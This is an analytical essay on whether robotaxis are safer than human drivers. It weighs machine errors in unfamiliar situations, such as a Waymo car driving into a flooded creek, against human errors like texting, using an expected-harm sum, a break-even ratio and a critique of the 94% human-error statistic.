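# Weighing machine failures in unfamiliar situations against human failures in familiar ones

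## Two kinds of driving failure and what makes a situation unfamiliar

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does the whole driving task, without human supervision, within set conditions. The Society of Automotive Engineers sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. The robotaxis that now carry passengers in US cities are at Level 4. They need no human driver within their operating domain, which is the places, roads, weather and times in which the ADS may drive. A Level 5 system could drive anywhere. Tesla's Autopilot and similar Level 2 features are not ADSs, because a person has to watch the road the whole time.

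Whether an ADS is safer than a person depends on how their different kinds of failure compare. People often crash in ordinary conditions because they are distracted, hurried, drunk or tired. An ADS avoids many of those crashes but can fail when something unusual happens.

A crash in Excelsior, Wisconsin, on the morning of 12 May 2023 is an example of the human kind of failure. A school bus was slowing for a stop on a straight two-lane highway, in daylight, on a dry road. Its driver had switched on the amber warning lights about 900 feet and 16 seconds before the bus came to a stop. A 17-year-old was texting in the pickup truck behind it, though he had been behind the same bus at its previous stop about a minute earlier. He looked up too late, swerved at about 54 mph, clipped the corner of the bus and killed a 13-year-old girl who was waiting to board. The driver behind him had seen the lights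 and begun to slow down. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, named the texting as the probable cause in its *Vehicle Collision with Stopped School Bus and Student Pedestrian* (2025).

The machine's kind of failure occurred in Texas on 20 April 2026, when an empty robotaxi from Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Alphabet, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. The system detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car slowed down and drove on. Traffic Technology Today reports that this happened in San Antonio and that the car ended up in Salado Creek. Waymo then recalled 3,791 driving systems. According to its filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, the car "may slow but not stop" for a flooded lane on higher-speed roads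 (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). Waymo's first remedy, on the day of the incident, was to shrink the operating domain to keep its cars off such roads when flooding was likely.

The teenager had every ability the situation required but was not looking. The robotaxi's sensors detected the hazard, but it responded incorrectly. Two cases are too few to support a broad conclusion, though. People also drive into floodwater, and one car in a creek doesn't show whether machines do it more often.

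### Two arguments about the same roads

People who favour automation start from crashes like the one in Wisconsin. A machine does not text, drink or get tired, and some form of human error precedes most crashes (NHTSA's well-known figure of 94% for serious crashes needs careful interpretation). *Driverless Motor Vehicles* (2021), an otherwise sceptical essay by former NTSB chair Christopher Hart, accepts that good automation could compensate for fatigue, distraction and impairment, and so greatly reduce a US death toll of nearly 40,000 a year. The argument is strong because it does not depend on exceptional driving. A system that drove no better than a sober, attentive adult, but did so every minute of every trip, would prevent a great deal of harm. Waymo also now reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or worse, over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, than it estimates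 human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

Steve Shwartz, who began as an AI researcher and later founded software companies, set out the sceptics' case in *Are Self-Driving Cars Really Safer Than Human Drivers?*, published in The Gradient in 2021. Drivers meet situations that driving schools do not always cover: a deer runs onto the highway, water covers the road, or the cars ahead fishtail up an icy hill. People manage by common sense, meaning everyday reasoning about what is likely to happen next. When a ball rolls into the street, for example, they realise a child may come after it. Shwartz wrote that nobody knew how to build such reasoning into a computer, so developers had to foresee every odd event and either write code for it or supply training examples. With 1.4 billion drivers in the world, each with at least one strange story, he did not see how anyone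 could foresee them all.

Hart came to a similar worry from aviation, where automation has a longer history. In his account, airliner automation seldom causes accidents by breaking down, and is much more likely to cause trouble when it works as built in circumstances its designers did not anticipate. His example is the airliner that landed on the Hudson River in 2009 after birds disabled both engines. The pilots had to glide an airliner, land it without power and land it on water, and they had trained for none of these. Just before they hit the water, a software feature meant to damp an unwanted oscillation kept them from raising the nose as far as they wanted.

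When Shwartz wrote, driverless operation meant a few small trials. Waymo now runs in 15 US cities and gave 15 million rides in 2025, according to *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) cites state regulator data showing 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone in September 2026. Evidently a car can work a big city every day without the complete list that Shwartz thought it would need. His article partly allowed for this, since he expected a restricted operating domain to reduce surprises and thought that a slow shuttle on a single road would meet hardly any. Sceptics can still argue that odd events keep happening, that machines handle some of them badly, and that the resulting harm may be large enough to matter.

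The two arguments are compatible. Supporters are mostly talking about ordinary miles and sceptics about strange ones, and each side could be right about the miles it has in mind. Weighing the two arguments requires two quantities that neither provides. The first is exposure, which is the amount of driving, or the number of encounters of a given kind, by which one divides a count of crashes. The second is the base rate, which is how often a kind of situation or crash occurs per unit of exposure. A machine might be ten times worse than a person in floods and still do less harm over a year, if floods are rare and it is enough better the rest of the time. If floods were common enough, or its advantage on dry roads small enough, it would do more harm.

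### Skills, rules and knowledge

A classification that the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen published in 1983 helps explain why people do well at the hard part of driving and badly at the easy part. Rasmussen distinguished three ways people control their actions. Skill-based behaviour is movement that has become automatic with practice, such as keeping a car between the lane lines. In rule-based behaviour, a person recognises a situation and applies a stored procedure, such as stopping at a stop sign. Knowledge-based behaviour is for situations that no stored rule quite fits, where the person has to work out a plan from a mental model of how things behave.

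Mary Cummings, an engineer who studies how people and automation share work, applied the scheme to autonomous systems in *Informing Autonomous System Design* (2018) and returned to it with driving examples in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (2021). Her version centres on uncertainty, which rises from skills to rules to knowledge. If leaves cover half of a stop sign, for example, the driver uses knowledge to infer what the sign is, then follows the ordinary rule for stop signs. Cummings adds a level above knowledge, expertise, for cases that only judgement can resolve, such as several traffic signs that contradict one another.

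The scheme also suggests why people fail where they do. An automatic skill takes very little attention, so the driver can give the rest to navigation, the traffic ahead or a phone. Looking at the phone usually doesn't cause a crash, because the skill keeps the truck in its lane. The Wisconsin driver presumably knew what flashing lights on a school bus mean, but he applied the rule too late because he missed the cue.

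Cummings considers skill-based control, at the easy end of the scale, an ideal candidate for automation where sensors are reliable and uncertainty is low, and she thinks most driving may be of this kind. Her example of the difficult end is a driverless shuttle that stopped behind a tractor-trailer. The truck's driver backed up slowly, expecting the shuttle to back up too, as any human driver would have done. The shuttle had no rule for this and could not reverse, and the two collided. In 2021 Cummings judged this kind of reasoning to be beyond machine learning "at least for the foreseeable future". That categorical judgment is hard to defend now that driverless cars have completed millions of rides in mixed traffic. The more modest prediction that machine errors should be concentrated where uncertainty is high, and human errors where attention is low, still seems reasonable.

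The flooded road fits the scheme a little awkwardly. The system had detected the water and had a response to it, which was to slow down. That looks more like a poor rule than missing knowledge, and engineers can replace a poor rule once they find it. The sceptic will answer that a person doesn't need a special rule about creeks.

### Why learned systems get worse away from their training data

Engineers train much of an ADS's behaviour instead of programming it by hand. They give a model many recorded examples and adjust its internal numbers until its outputs match the right answers. This constrains the model's behaviour on inputs that resemble the examples. The model also produces outputs for inputs that resemble none of them, but training constrains those outputs very little.

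Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, illustrates how this goes wrong in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*. Suppose that all the training data on road grip come from dry days and rainy days. A road that is still damp after rain lies between the two groups, and the model may arbitrarily treat it as fully dry or fully wet. A frozen road lies far outside both, so the model has no basis for any particular response. Engineers call such inputs out-of-distribution. Koopman's team once tested an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because it hadn't been trained in rain or around construction sites, where people wear it.

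Cummings calls this brittleness and adds that even a tiny change in the input can cause it. In one experiment she cites, researchers put four black and white stickers on a stop sign, and a vision algorithm classified it as a 45 mph speed limit sign, an error no human driver would make.

More data can fix any gap that someone has noticed, but Koopman doubts that it can ever solve the whole problem, because there are so many rare situations that their combined risk stays significant even though each one is unlikely. People also face situations outside their experience. Koopman describes them as muddling through, partly because they understand the world well enough to extrapolate and partly because they notice that something feels wrong and slow down to give themselves time. A driver can slow down this way without understanding the hazard. An ADS could do the same if it could detect that a situation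 was unfamiliar, but learned models tend to be overconfident in just those cases.

### Unfamiliar to whom?

So far "unusual" has meant unusual to people, but how familiar a situation is to a machine depends on its training data. Experienced drivers find a traffic signal that has lost power a fairly ordinary nuisance, and they treat the junction as a stop and take turns. Such signals can be rare in training data, and a power cut like San Francisco's in December 2025 puts many robotaxis in front of them on the same evening. Koopman lists other things that are common in the world but may be missing from a training set, such as heavy parkas in summer, or high-visibility vests if the test fleet always avoided construction zones.

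Both kinds of failure happen around construction zones. Waymo recalled its software again in June 2026, and the remedy in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) is an update to help its cars avoid entering freeway construction zones and detect when they are inside one. Most commuters are familiar with construction zones. Yet in July 2024, near Kenly, North Carolina, a truck going about 70 mph hit the slow queue behind a lane closure on a clear, dry afternoon, and five people died. The driver had held commercial driving jobs since 2015. In *Multivehicle Work Zone Collision and Postcrash Fire on Interstate 95* (2026), the NTSB attributes the crash to his inattention but could not establish why he was inattentive.

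A machine can also be familiar with situations that are new to nearly every human driver. Waymo equates its driverless mileage with more than 300 human lifetimes of driving, so an event that a person meets once in a lifetime on the same roads has happened to the fleet a few hundred times on average. If engineers find those encounters in the logs and train on them, the event becomes routine for the machine.

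Many unfamiliar situations are new combinations of familiar objects. Koopman gives the example of a stop sign, a pole and a pedestrian, all of which any decent training set will include. If the pole stands in the ground and the pedestrian is resting a hand on it, the car should stop, let the person cross and then go. If the person is instead a construction worker holding the pole, the car should stop and stay there until the worker turns the sign round to "slow". A hundred ordinary objects yield 161,700 different sets of three. Nearly all of these make no difference to how one should drive, but nobody has a list of the ones that do.

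Koopman's working definition of an edge case is anything under-represented in, or missing from, the training data, however common people find it. This is the right idea, but he adds that any mistake an ADS makes without an equipment fault shows by definition that it met an edge case. That may be a healthy attitude for engineers, but it is circular for comparing harms, because a machine could then never fail in a familiar situation and there would be nothing to measure. We therefore have to classify a situation before considering its outcome. A familiar situation is one of a kind that the driver, human or machine, has met or been trained on many times, and an unfamiliar situation is one the driver has little or no experience with. The words "of a kind" are still somewhat vague, because every situation is unique if described in enough detail. Outsiders also rarely see a company's training data,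 so they have to guess which situations its cars have met.

Operators can also draw on a person's familiarity with a situation through remote assistance, in which a distant human advises an ADS that requests help but does not steer the vehicle directly. An assistant might confirm whether a signal is really red, for example. Koopman regards today's robotaxis as hybrids of computer and human for this reason. The machine's side of any comparison therefore includes the assistants and their mistakes. An assistant needs an accurate picture of the scene, which can take tens of seconds to form, and then enough time and control to act. The software must first detect that it needs help, and a model that misjudges a flooded road with high confidence will not send the request.

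## Writing the comparison as a sum of expected harm

The texting driver in Wisconsin and the robotaxi in the flood can go into the same sum. Take any kind of situation that a car can meet, such as a slowing vehicle ahead or water across the lane. It adds to a driver's total harm according to how often it comes up per mile, how likely the driver is to crash when it does, and how bad such a crash is on average. Multiplying the three and adding up over every kind of situation gives the driver's expected harm, meaning the average over a very long distance:

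harm per mile = sum, over all kinds of situation, of (frequency × chance of a crash × average severity)

Engineers who assess ADSs use a similar sum. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) multiplies exposure, crash probability and consequences for each scenario and integrates the product over the operating domain. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) splits the terms more finely: the rate of the scenario, the probability that the car then behaves in a certain way, the probability that this leads to a collision, and the probability that the collision injures someone. The robotaxi in Texas was empty, so the probability that a collision would injure anyone inside it was zero.

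ISO 26262, the established standard for faults in car electronics, also has a factor for human rescue. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes this factor, controllability, as the ability of an average driver in suitable condition to avoid the harm once something has gone wrong. A highly automated car may have nobody who can do this, so its controllability is generally rated C3, the worst class. Any rescue then has to come from the software, and the chance of a crash has to include the times the software fails to provide it.

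### What goes missing when a factor is left out

The chance of failure is a poor guide by itself, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a driver comes up behind a slowing vehicle once a mile and hits it one time in a million. The driver also meets a flooded lane ten times in a million miles and crashes one time in 100. Each flooded lane is 10,000 times as likely to cause a crash as each slowing vehicle, but flooded lanes cause only 0.1 crashes per million miles, while slowing vehicles cause 1.

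The expected harm from a failure also depends on where it happens. Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, modelled a car that overlooks 1 in 1,000 hazards, and placed this weakness in one driving condition at a time, keeping the probability of failure the same. At high speed, this weakness raised the probability of a serious accident more between intersections than at them. At low speed, where the model allows only minor accidents, it did more damage at intersections.

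Vivid cases leave out exposure, the number of times a failure could have happened. The robotaxi in the creek is one failure out of an unknown number of encounters with flooded roads. The annual death toll that supporters of automation often cite has the same defect, because it counts the failures of human drivers without the trips on which they did fine. *Are Autonomous Cars Really Safer Than Human Drivers?*, written by a human factors researcher for *Scientific American*, asks whether people have one collision per billion chances to crash or one per trillion. Nobody had counted those chances, and people quickly forget the ones that don't end in a crash.

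### The break-even ratio

The full sum has far too many terms to fill in. A cruder version with one term for familiar situations and one for unfamiliar ones is enough to show what the argument depends on.

Situations need to be sorted into familiar and unfamiliar in the same way for human and machine drivers. Here "unfamiliar" means unfamiliar to people, so a junction with dead traffic signals counts as familiar even if a machine has hardly ever seen one, and a robotaxi's mistakes there reduce its advantage in familiar situations. Without this rule, each term in the sum would cover different events for the two drivers, and dividing one driver's term by the other's would be meaningless.

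Now set the total harm from human driving to 1. The familiar share, w, is the fraction of that harm that arises in familiar situations, which leaves 1 − w for the unfamiliar ones. The routine reduction, r, is the fraction of the familiar harm that the machine avoids. It is a net figure, so any new kinds of crash that the machine causes on ordinary roads count against it. The unfamiliar-harm ratio, k, is the machine's harm in unfamiliar situations divided by the human's, over the same exposure. The machine's total is then:

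machine harm = w(1 − r) + (1 − w)k

The machine breaks even when this equals 1. Solving for k gives the break-even ratio:

k* = 1 + rw / (1 − w)

The 1 is there because a machine that did as much harm as people do in unfamiliar situations would have nothing to make up for in familiar ones. The rest is the harm the machine avoids in familiar situations, rw, divided by the harm people do in unfamiliar ones.

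Suppose the machine avoids 80% of familiar harm, so r = 0.8. If 95% of human harm is familiar, the machine does 0.19 units of harm in familiar situations and can do another 0.81 before it reaches the human total of 1. People do 0.05 units in unfamiliar situations, so the machine could do 0.81 / 0.05 = 16.2 times as much harm as people there and still match the human total. If only 60% of human harm is familiar, the machine does 0.12 units in familiar situations and can do another 0.88 in unfamiliar ones. People do 0.40 units there, so the machine could do only 2.2 times as much harm as they do.

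Supporters of automation tend to picture something like the first case and sceptics something like the second. Estimates of w have to come from crash surveys, which can't easily settle the disagreement. When w is high, k* is very sensitive to it. Raising w from 0.95 to 0.98 takes the break-even ratio from 16.2 to 40.2, and no survey sorts crashes finely enough to tell those two shares apart with confidence. The value of w also depends on where the analyst draws the line between familiar and unfamiliar. Counting a deer on the road as familiar raises both w and k*, but it may also change the machine's actual k, because the machine's record with deer moves into the other term. The machine's total stays the same however the events are sorted, so a break-even ratio means very little without its definition of "unfamiliar".

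### Why a high familiar share does not settle it

A more serious problem is easier to see in crashes than in fractions. Suppose human drivers have 4 crashes per million miles. This is close to the real figure for the places where Waymo was driving. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found 4.06 police-reported crash involvements per million miles for human drivers there between 2021 and 2024, excluding freeways. Suppose also that 0.2 of the 4 crashes happen in unfamiliar situations, which makes w 0.95 if all crashes are equally severe. That split is an assumption, as is everything that follows from it.

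Suppose also that people crash in 1 of every 100 unfamiliar events. Their 0.2 unfamiliar crashes per million miles then imply 20 such events, and in 19.8 of them, on average, the driver coped and no record exists. The machine has 80% fewer familiar crashes than people, 0.76 instead of 3.8, so it would match the human total of 4 if it had 3.24 crashes in the 20 unfamiliar events, or 16.2 per 100. A machine that crashes in 20 of every 100 has 4 unfamiliar crashes and 4.76 crashes in total. That is 19% more than people have, even though the machine is much better at routine driving and 95% of human crashes happen in familiar situations.

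Because the starting rate is only 1 in 100, even a ratio of 16.2 puts the limit at failure in 16.2% of strange events. A machine that handles five out of six strange events fails in about 16.7% of them, which is over the limit.

The figure of 1 in 100 was a guess, and the crash records would look the same if it were wrong. The 0.2 unfamiliar crashes might come from 2 events that people handle fairly badly or from 200 that they handle extremely well:

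| Unfamiliar events per million miles | People crash in | Machine breaks even if it crashes in | Total crashes per million miles for a machine that crashes in 20 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 of 100 | no limit: even crashing every time leaves it ahead | 1.16 |
| 20 | 1 of 100 | 16.2 of 100 | 4.76 |
| 200 | 0.1 of 100 | 1.62 of 100 | 40.76 |

In all three rows, people have 4 crashes per million miles, w is 0.95 and k* is 16.2. The machine cannot reach that ratio in the top row, because it would have to crash more than once per event. The same machine is far safer than people in the top row and ten times as dangerous as people in the bottom row.

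Rearranging the sum shows what is going on:

break-even chance of a crash = human chance of a crash + (familiar crashes avoided ÷ number of unfamiliar events)

In the middle row this is 0.01 + 3.04/20 = 0.162. The calculation no longer uses the familiar share, but it still needs the number of unfamiliar events. Crash files do not contain that number, because an event that someone handled well leaves no police report.

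The familiar share, w, depends partly on how well people adapt. Suppose there are still 20 unfamiliar events and 3.8 familiar crashes per million miles, but drivers crash in 10 of 100 unfamiliar events. They then have 2 such crashes per million miles and 5.8 in all, so w is about 0.66 and the break-even ratio falls to about 2.5. Even with this lower ratio, the machine that crashes in 20 of 100 unfamiliar events is now safer than the drivers, with 4.76 crashes to their 5.8. Drivers who improvise well raise w and therefore the break-even ratio, but they also crash less, which makes them harder for a machine to beat. A high w therefore doesn't prove that unfamiliar events hardly matter, because it can result from human skill rather than a property of the roads.

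Comparing the types of crashes that machines and people have does not solve this problem. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared the mix of crash types in federal reports on all ADS operators with the mix in human driving. Single-vehicle crashes made up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars, roughly a fifth to a half of the human share depending on the method. Jang says that such a comparison cannot show whether an ADS crashes more or less often. A crash type's share can fall because that type became rarer or because other types became more common.

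The sum needs a count of opportunities, which road-safety researchers have wanted for a long time. A list of definitions kept by the Federal Highway Administration includes one from 1973 that defines risk as the probability of an accident "given the opportunity for one". Rune Elvik (2014), in *Towards a general theory of the relationship between exposure and risk*, proposed measuring exposure in events instead of miles, where an event is anything brief and local that could become an accident and that makes demands on a road user's thinking. *Some implications of an event-based definition of exposure* (2015) treats each event as a trial, like a coin toss, so that risk is the proportion of events that end in an accident. Popov and colleagues want developers to record how many hazards led to accidents and how many did not, and see no conceptual difficulty in doing so. They are probably right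 about events such as a car braking ahead, but events that nobody has thought to define are harder to count, and they concede that the rarer the event, the wider the uncertainty around any estimate. Evidence on how much harm people prevent has to come from fields that record successes, which aviation does better than road traffic.

### Weighting by severity

The sum so far counts every crash equally. Most people would consider a death far worse than a dented bumper, so the sum needs weights, and governments publish some. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at $14.2 million for 2025, a figure it calls the value of a statistical life. *Crash Cost Methodology* (2026), from FMCSA, the federal agency that regulates trucks and buses, applies the same idea to crashes. It puts the average cost, in 2023 dollars, at about $49,000 for a crash without injuries, $331,000 for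 a crash with injuries and $15.2 million for a fatal crash. By these weights, a fatal crash is as bad as about 46 crashes with injuries or 309 without.

Weighting by severity has a large effect. About 0.6% of the human crash involvements with known outcomes that Teoh and colleagues counted were fatal. With the truck-and-bus weights, which are only a stand-in for car weights, that 0.6% accounts for more than a third of the total cost. A severity-weighted comparison therefore depends heavily on a small number of events that barely affect a crash count.

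Suppose unfamiliar crashes are three times as severe as familiar ones, for people and machine alike. With the weights above, a rise in the fatal share from 0.6% to about 4% is enough to produce this difference. In the example with 20 events, human harm becomes 3.8 + 0.6 = 4.4 units, w falls to 0.86, and the machine breaks even at about 6 crashes in 100 events instead of 16. A machine that crashes in 10 of 100 would have fewer crashes than people (2.76 against 4) but cause more harm (6.76 units against 4.4). Adjusting for severity can also raise the break-even point, because many unfamiliar situations happen at walking pace, like those with the shuttle and the reversing truck. If unfamiliar crashes were only a third as severe as familiar ones, the machine would break even at about 47 in 100.

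The choice of measure already changes the results for real fleets. Teoh and colleagues found 68% fewer crashes per mile for driverless Waymo cars than for human drivers, but 81% fewer crashes with injury or death. Part of the gap is because 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the comparison had nobody inside to be hurt. Jang estimates that, for driverless cars from all operators, empty vehicles explain about 42% of the difference between machine and human crashes in how often someone is injured. Whether this should count in the machine's favor is debatable. An empty car has no occupants to injure, but a private driver might not have driven those empty miles at all.

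The weights contain a moral judgment. FMCSA counts the suffering from a minor injury as 0.003 of a life, so about 333 minor injuries equal one death, before counting medical bills and lost work. Someone who thinks that figure is too low or too high will get different values of w, r and k from the same crashes.

### Changing where the cars drive

The frequencies in the sum apply only to a particular set of roads, hours and weather. If a restriction like the one Waymo imposed after the Texas flood removed half of the 20 unfamiliar events per million miles and changed nothing else, people driving under the same limits would have 3.8 + 0.1 = 3.9 crashes per million miles. The machine that crashes in 20 of 100 unfamiliar events would have 0.76 + 2 = 2.76, so it would go from worse than people to clearly better even though it still crashed in the same share of those events. If the operator instead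 expanded into places with 60 such events per million miles, the same machine would have 12.76 crashes per million miles and people would have 4.4.

This simple version holds the chance of a crash fixed while the frequency changes, which is unlikely to be quite true. Elvik, in *Laws of accident causation*, proposes that, in general, accident rates per unit of exposure fall with experience, and a risk factor has a larger effect the more rarely people encounter it. A fleet that moved somewhere with three times as many strange events would presumably get better at some of them. The driver also affects how many events there are, by avoiding some emergencies through caution or creating new ones by braking for no reason, so k has to include any difference in how often the machine gets into trouble as well as how it copes. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023)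 describes a case study by de Gelder and colleagues that took its exposure figures from experienced human drivers on a prescribed route. An ADS on the same route might not meet quite the same scenarios.

The human side of the comparison has to cover the same mix of driving as the machine's. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, divide a county into cells of a little over a square kilometre and average the human crash rates across them, weighting each cell by the miles Waymo's cars drove there. In San Francisco this raised the human benchmark by 10% to 47%, depending on crash severity, because the robotaxis spent more of their time in places where people crash a lot. All five researchers worked for Waymo, and a higher human benchmark makes the company's cars look safer, but the human crash and mileage data are public and the reasoning is sound. The right benchmark also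 changes as a service grows. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues report in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* that Waymo's early driving in San Francisco was in areas with a human crash rate below the county average. After the commercial launch, the benchmark for its driving was over 30% above that average.

The correction can also reduce the machine's advantage. In the data from Teoh and colleagues, San Francisco accounts for 32% of Waymo's miles but only 12% of the human miles, and its human crash rate, 2.40 per million miles, is the lowest of the four cities. Weighting each city's human rate by Waymo's mileage lowers the overall human rate from 4.06 to about 3.84 and the machine's advantage from 68% to 67%. The change is trivial, but it goes in the opposite direction from the adjustment within San Francisco.

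This method works for places because road agencies estimate how many miles people drive in each one. Nobody publishes a similar estimate of how often drivers meet a flooded lane or a worker holding a stop sign. Two fleets could therefore drive the same number of miles in each neighbourhood and still differ in how many unusual events they met.

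## Estimating the harm people cause in familiar conditions

The familiar share, w, has more evidence behind it than any other term in the sum, because crashes leave records. Arguments about it usually start from the 94% of US crashes that people attribute to human error. That figure comes from a careful survey that did not measure w.

### Where the 94% comes from

In 2005 Congress authorised NHTSA to study what happens just before crashes. The previous on-scene study, in Indiana, dated from 1979. From July 2005 to December 2007, researchers in 24 parts of the country listened to police and ambulance radio during randomly selected blocks of time and drove to crashes as they happened. They went quickly because evidence disappears and people rethink their accounts once they leave the scene, according to NHTSA's *National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2008). The researchers interviewed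 drivers and witnesses, inspected the vehicles and the road, and recorded at least 600 items of data on each crash. NHTSA based its national estimates on about 5,470 crashes, weighting each by how likely it was to enter the sample so that together they represent about 2.2 million crashes.

For each crash, the researchers reconstructed a simple chain of events. The critical pre-crash event was whatever made the collision unavoidable, such as a car drifting over the lane line. The critical reason was the immediate reason for that event, and often the last failure in the chain. The researchers normally assigned each crash one critical reason and attributed it to a driver, a vehicle or the environment. They listed anything else that might have raised the risk as an associated factor.

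NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2018) assigned the critical reason to a driver in 94% of crashes, give or take 2.2 points, and to vehicles, the environment and unknown reasons in about 2% each. Among the crashes assigned to drivers, 41% (about 39% of all the crashes) involved recognition errors, such as looking at a phone or failing to check a side road. Another 33% involved decision errors, such as driving too fast for the conditions or misjudging a gap in traffic. Performance errors, such as steering too sharply to correct a drift, made up 11%. In 7%, the driver had stopped functioning, most often by falling asleep, and the remaining 8% involved other errors.

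The sample has large gaps. It covers no crashes between midnight and 6 a.m. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts 2024 Data* (2026) reports that alcohol impairment among drivers in fatal crashes is three times as high at night as during the day, so the sample probably underrepresents drunk drivers. It also misses most minor crashes, because a crash qualified only if an ambulance had been sent, the police were still there and at least one car or light truck needed towing. From a separate survey completed in 2010, NHTSA estimated that about 30% of crashes are never reported to the police, and most of those only damage property.

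The survey also covers few deaths. Its databook of variables, *National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (Singh, 2008), lists a death in only 1.9% of the weighted crashes, so the 94% figure mainly describes crashes in which no one died.

### Why 94% is not the familiar share

NHTSA warns that a critical reason is "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash", or as an assignment of fault. The Indiana study found that human error contributed to 92.6% of crashes, and people similarly misread this as meaning that drivers caused them. In *Accident Statistics on Driver Error*, Green quotes Shinar, one of the study's researchers, complaining that people cite it "for the wrong reason". Shinar's point was that the study identified behaviour that, if different, would have prevented the crash, and that its researchers had never claimed to identify causes.

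Green objects that the result depends on what counts as a chance to avoid the crash. Nearly every crash contains a driver error if drivers err whenever a person could conceivably have reacted in time, but far fewer do if the test is what drivers are likely to manage in the circumstances. Green also suspects that agencies like the high number because it brings them bigger budgets. He offers little evidence for this, but his argument about definitions doesn't depend on it.

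Two of the survey's cases show how much the assigned cause depends on the researcher's judgment. In one, a woman driving a pickup truck with almost no tread on its rear tyres lost control while trying to pass a minivan in heavy rain, and hit a barrier. The researchers assigned this crash to the driver, for going too fast for the conditions. *Challenging common assumptions around autonomous vehicles to maximize safety* (Mueller, 2022) reproduces the other case, in which a Toyota with no tread on its rear tyres slid off a wet downhill curve into a utility pole. The researchers assigned that crash to the vehicle, for its tyres, and listed excessive speed as an associated factor. The share of crashes assigned to vehicles is probably also too low, because nobody inspected the cars in detail and the researchers mostly noted faults visible from outside.

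Road design also contributes to crashes, even where a driver made the last mistake. Drawing on the Indiana data, the National Academies' *What Causes Roadway Crashes?* (2024) attributes about 57% of crashes to drivers' behaviour, such as drinking, fatigue or inattention. It attributes about another 30% to roads that demand more than people can reliably do, such as an exit ramp that comes so soon after its sign that a driver misses it and swerves.

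Even if researchers could identify the true cause of every crash, they would not have measured w. A crash's critical reason is who or what failed last, whereas w depends on whether the situation was familiar. If a driver swerves too hard to avoid a mattress on the highway and rolls the car, that would normally count as a performance error by the driver, even though few drivers have much experience with such obstacles. Conversely, about half of the crashes assigned to the environment involved slick roads, which most drivers have encountered many times. Some of the 94% therefore belongs to unfamiliar situations and some of the remaining 6% to familiar ones, so 94% could be too high or too low as an estimate of w.

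### How many of these crashes a machine would avoid

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, re-sorted the same crashes into five categories in *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?* (Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby, 2020). A crash could fall into several categories. "Sensing and perceiving" covered drivers who missed a hazard or saw it too late, and "predicting" covered wrong guesses about what other road users would do. "Planning and deciding" included speeding, tailgating and illegal manoeuvres. "Execution" meant poor control of the car, and "incapacitation" meant drink, drugs, illness or sleep.

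They then imagined that every vehicle on the road drove itself, saw perfectly and was never incapacitated, but otherwise made the same mistakes as people. Such cars would avoid the 23% of crashes that involved only sensing errors and the 10% that involved incapacitation. The other two-thirds could still happen. Planning and deciding errors were involved in 41% of all crashes, execution errors in 23% and prediction errors in 17%. Speeding was a factor in 23%.

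News reports turned this into a forecast that self-driving cars would prevent only a third of crashes. Partners for Automated Vehicle Education, a coalition of companies and advocacy groups, objected that developers would obviously not build cars that speed and tailgate. Axios' *Between the lines on a recent self-driving car study* quotes the objection that assuming otherwise was "like saying that a marble won't roll very far if it's not round". A company can program its cars to obey speed limits and keep a safe distance.

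The two sides disagreed less than this suggests. IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) says that cars could avoid more crashes if developers put safety ahead of speed and convenience, but IIHS worried that riders would want the opposite. That worry seems more serious for a car that its owner can adjust than for a robotaxi whose operator answers for every crash. IIHS was also right that putting safety first isn't enough to prevent errors in prediction and execution. It cites the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The system struggled to identify her at the side of the road, then failed to predict that she would cross and did not take the right evasive action.

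The dispute mostly concerns the routine reduction, r, and hardly affects w. Someone who speeds down a street he drives every day is in a familiar situation whether or not a machine would have kept to the limit. If machines avoided only the crashes in IIHS's first group, they would prevent 33% of crashes. Also avoiding every crash with a planning or deciding error would raise that to 74%, though this is optimistic because many of those crashes had other contributing factors. The 68% reduction in police-reported crashes that Teoh and colleagues measured for driverless Waymo cars is much closer to the higher figure, although the kinds of crashes and roads differ.

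### Drink, speed, distraction and fatigue

The survey is nearly 20 years old, and newer figures on deaths fill some of its gaps. In 2024, US traffic crashes killed 39,254 people, according to NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026). Crashes with a driver over the 0.08 alcohol limit accounted for 30% of the deaths, crashes involving speeding for 29%, distraction for 8.2% and drowsiness for 1.6%.

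These shares add up to 69%, but that counts some deaths more than once. Of the 41,912 drivers of cars and light trucks in fatal crashes, 9,078 were over the alcohol limit, 7,439 were speeding, and 3,008 were both. So 13,509 drivers, or 32%, were in at least one of these groups. Many of the others did nothing to cause the crash. If the two groups overlap as much for deaths as for drivers, alcohol or speeding played a part in about 48% of deaths. NHTSA's breakdown of overlaps also covers seat belts, but not distraction or fatigue.

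Most drunk driving clearly belongs in w. The National Safety Council's *Alcohol-Impaired Driving* reports that 88% of alcohol-impaired crashes happen in good weather and 35% on residential streets. Speeding is less clear, because NHTSA's definition includes driving too fast for the conditions, and those conditions might be unfamiliar, such as a freak ice storm.

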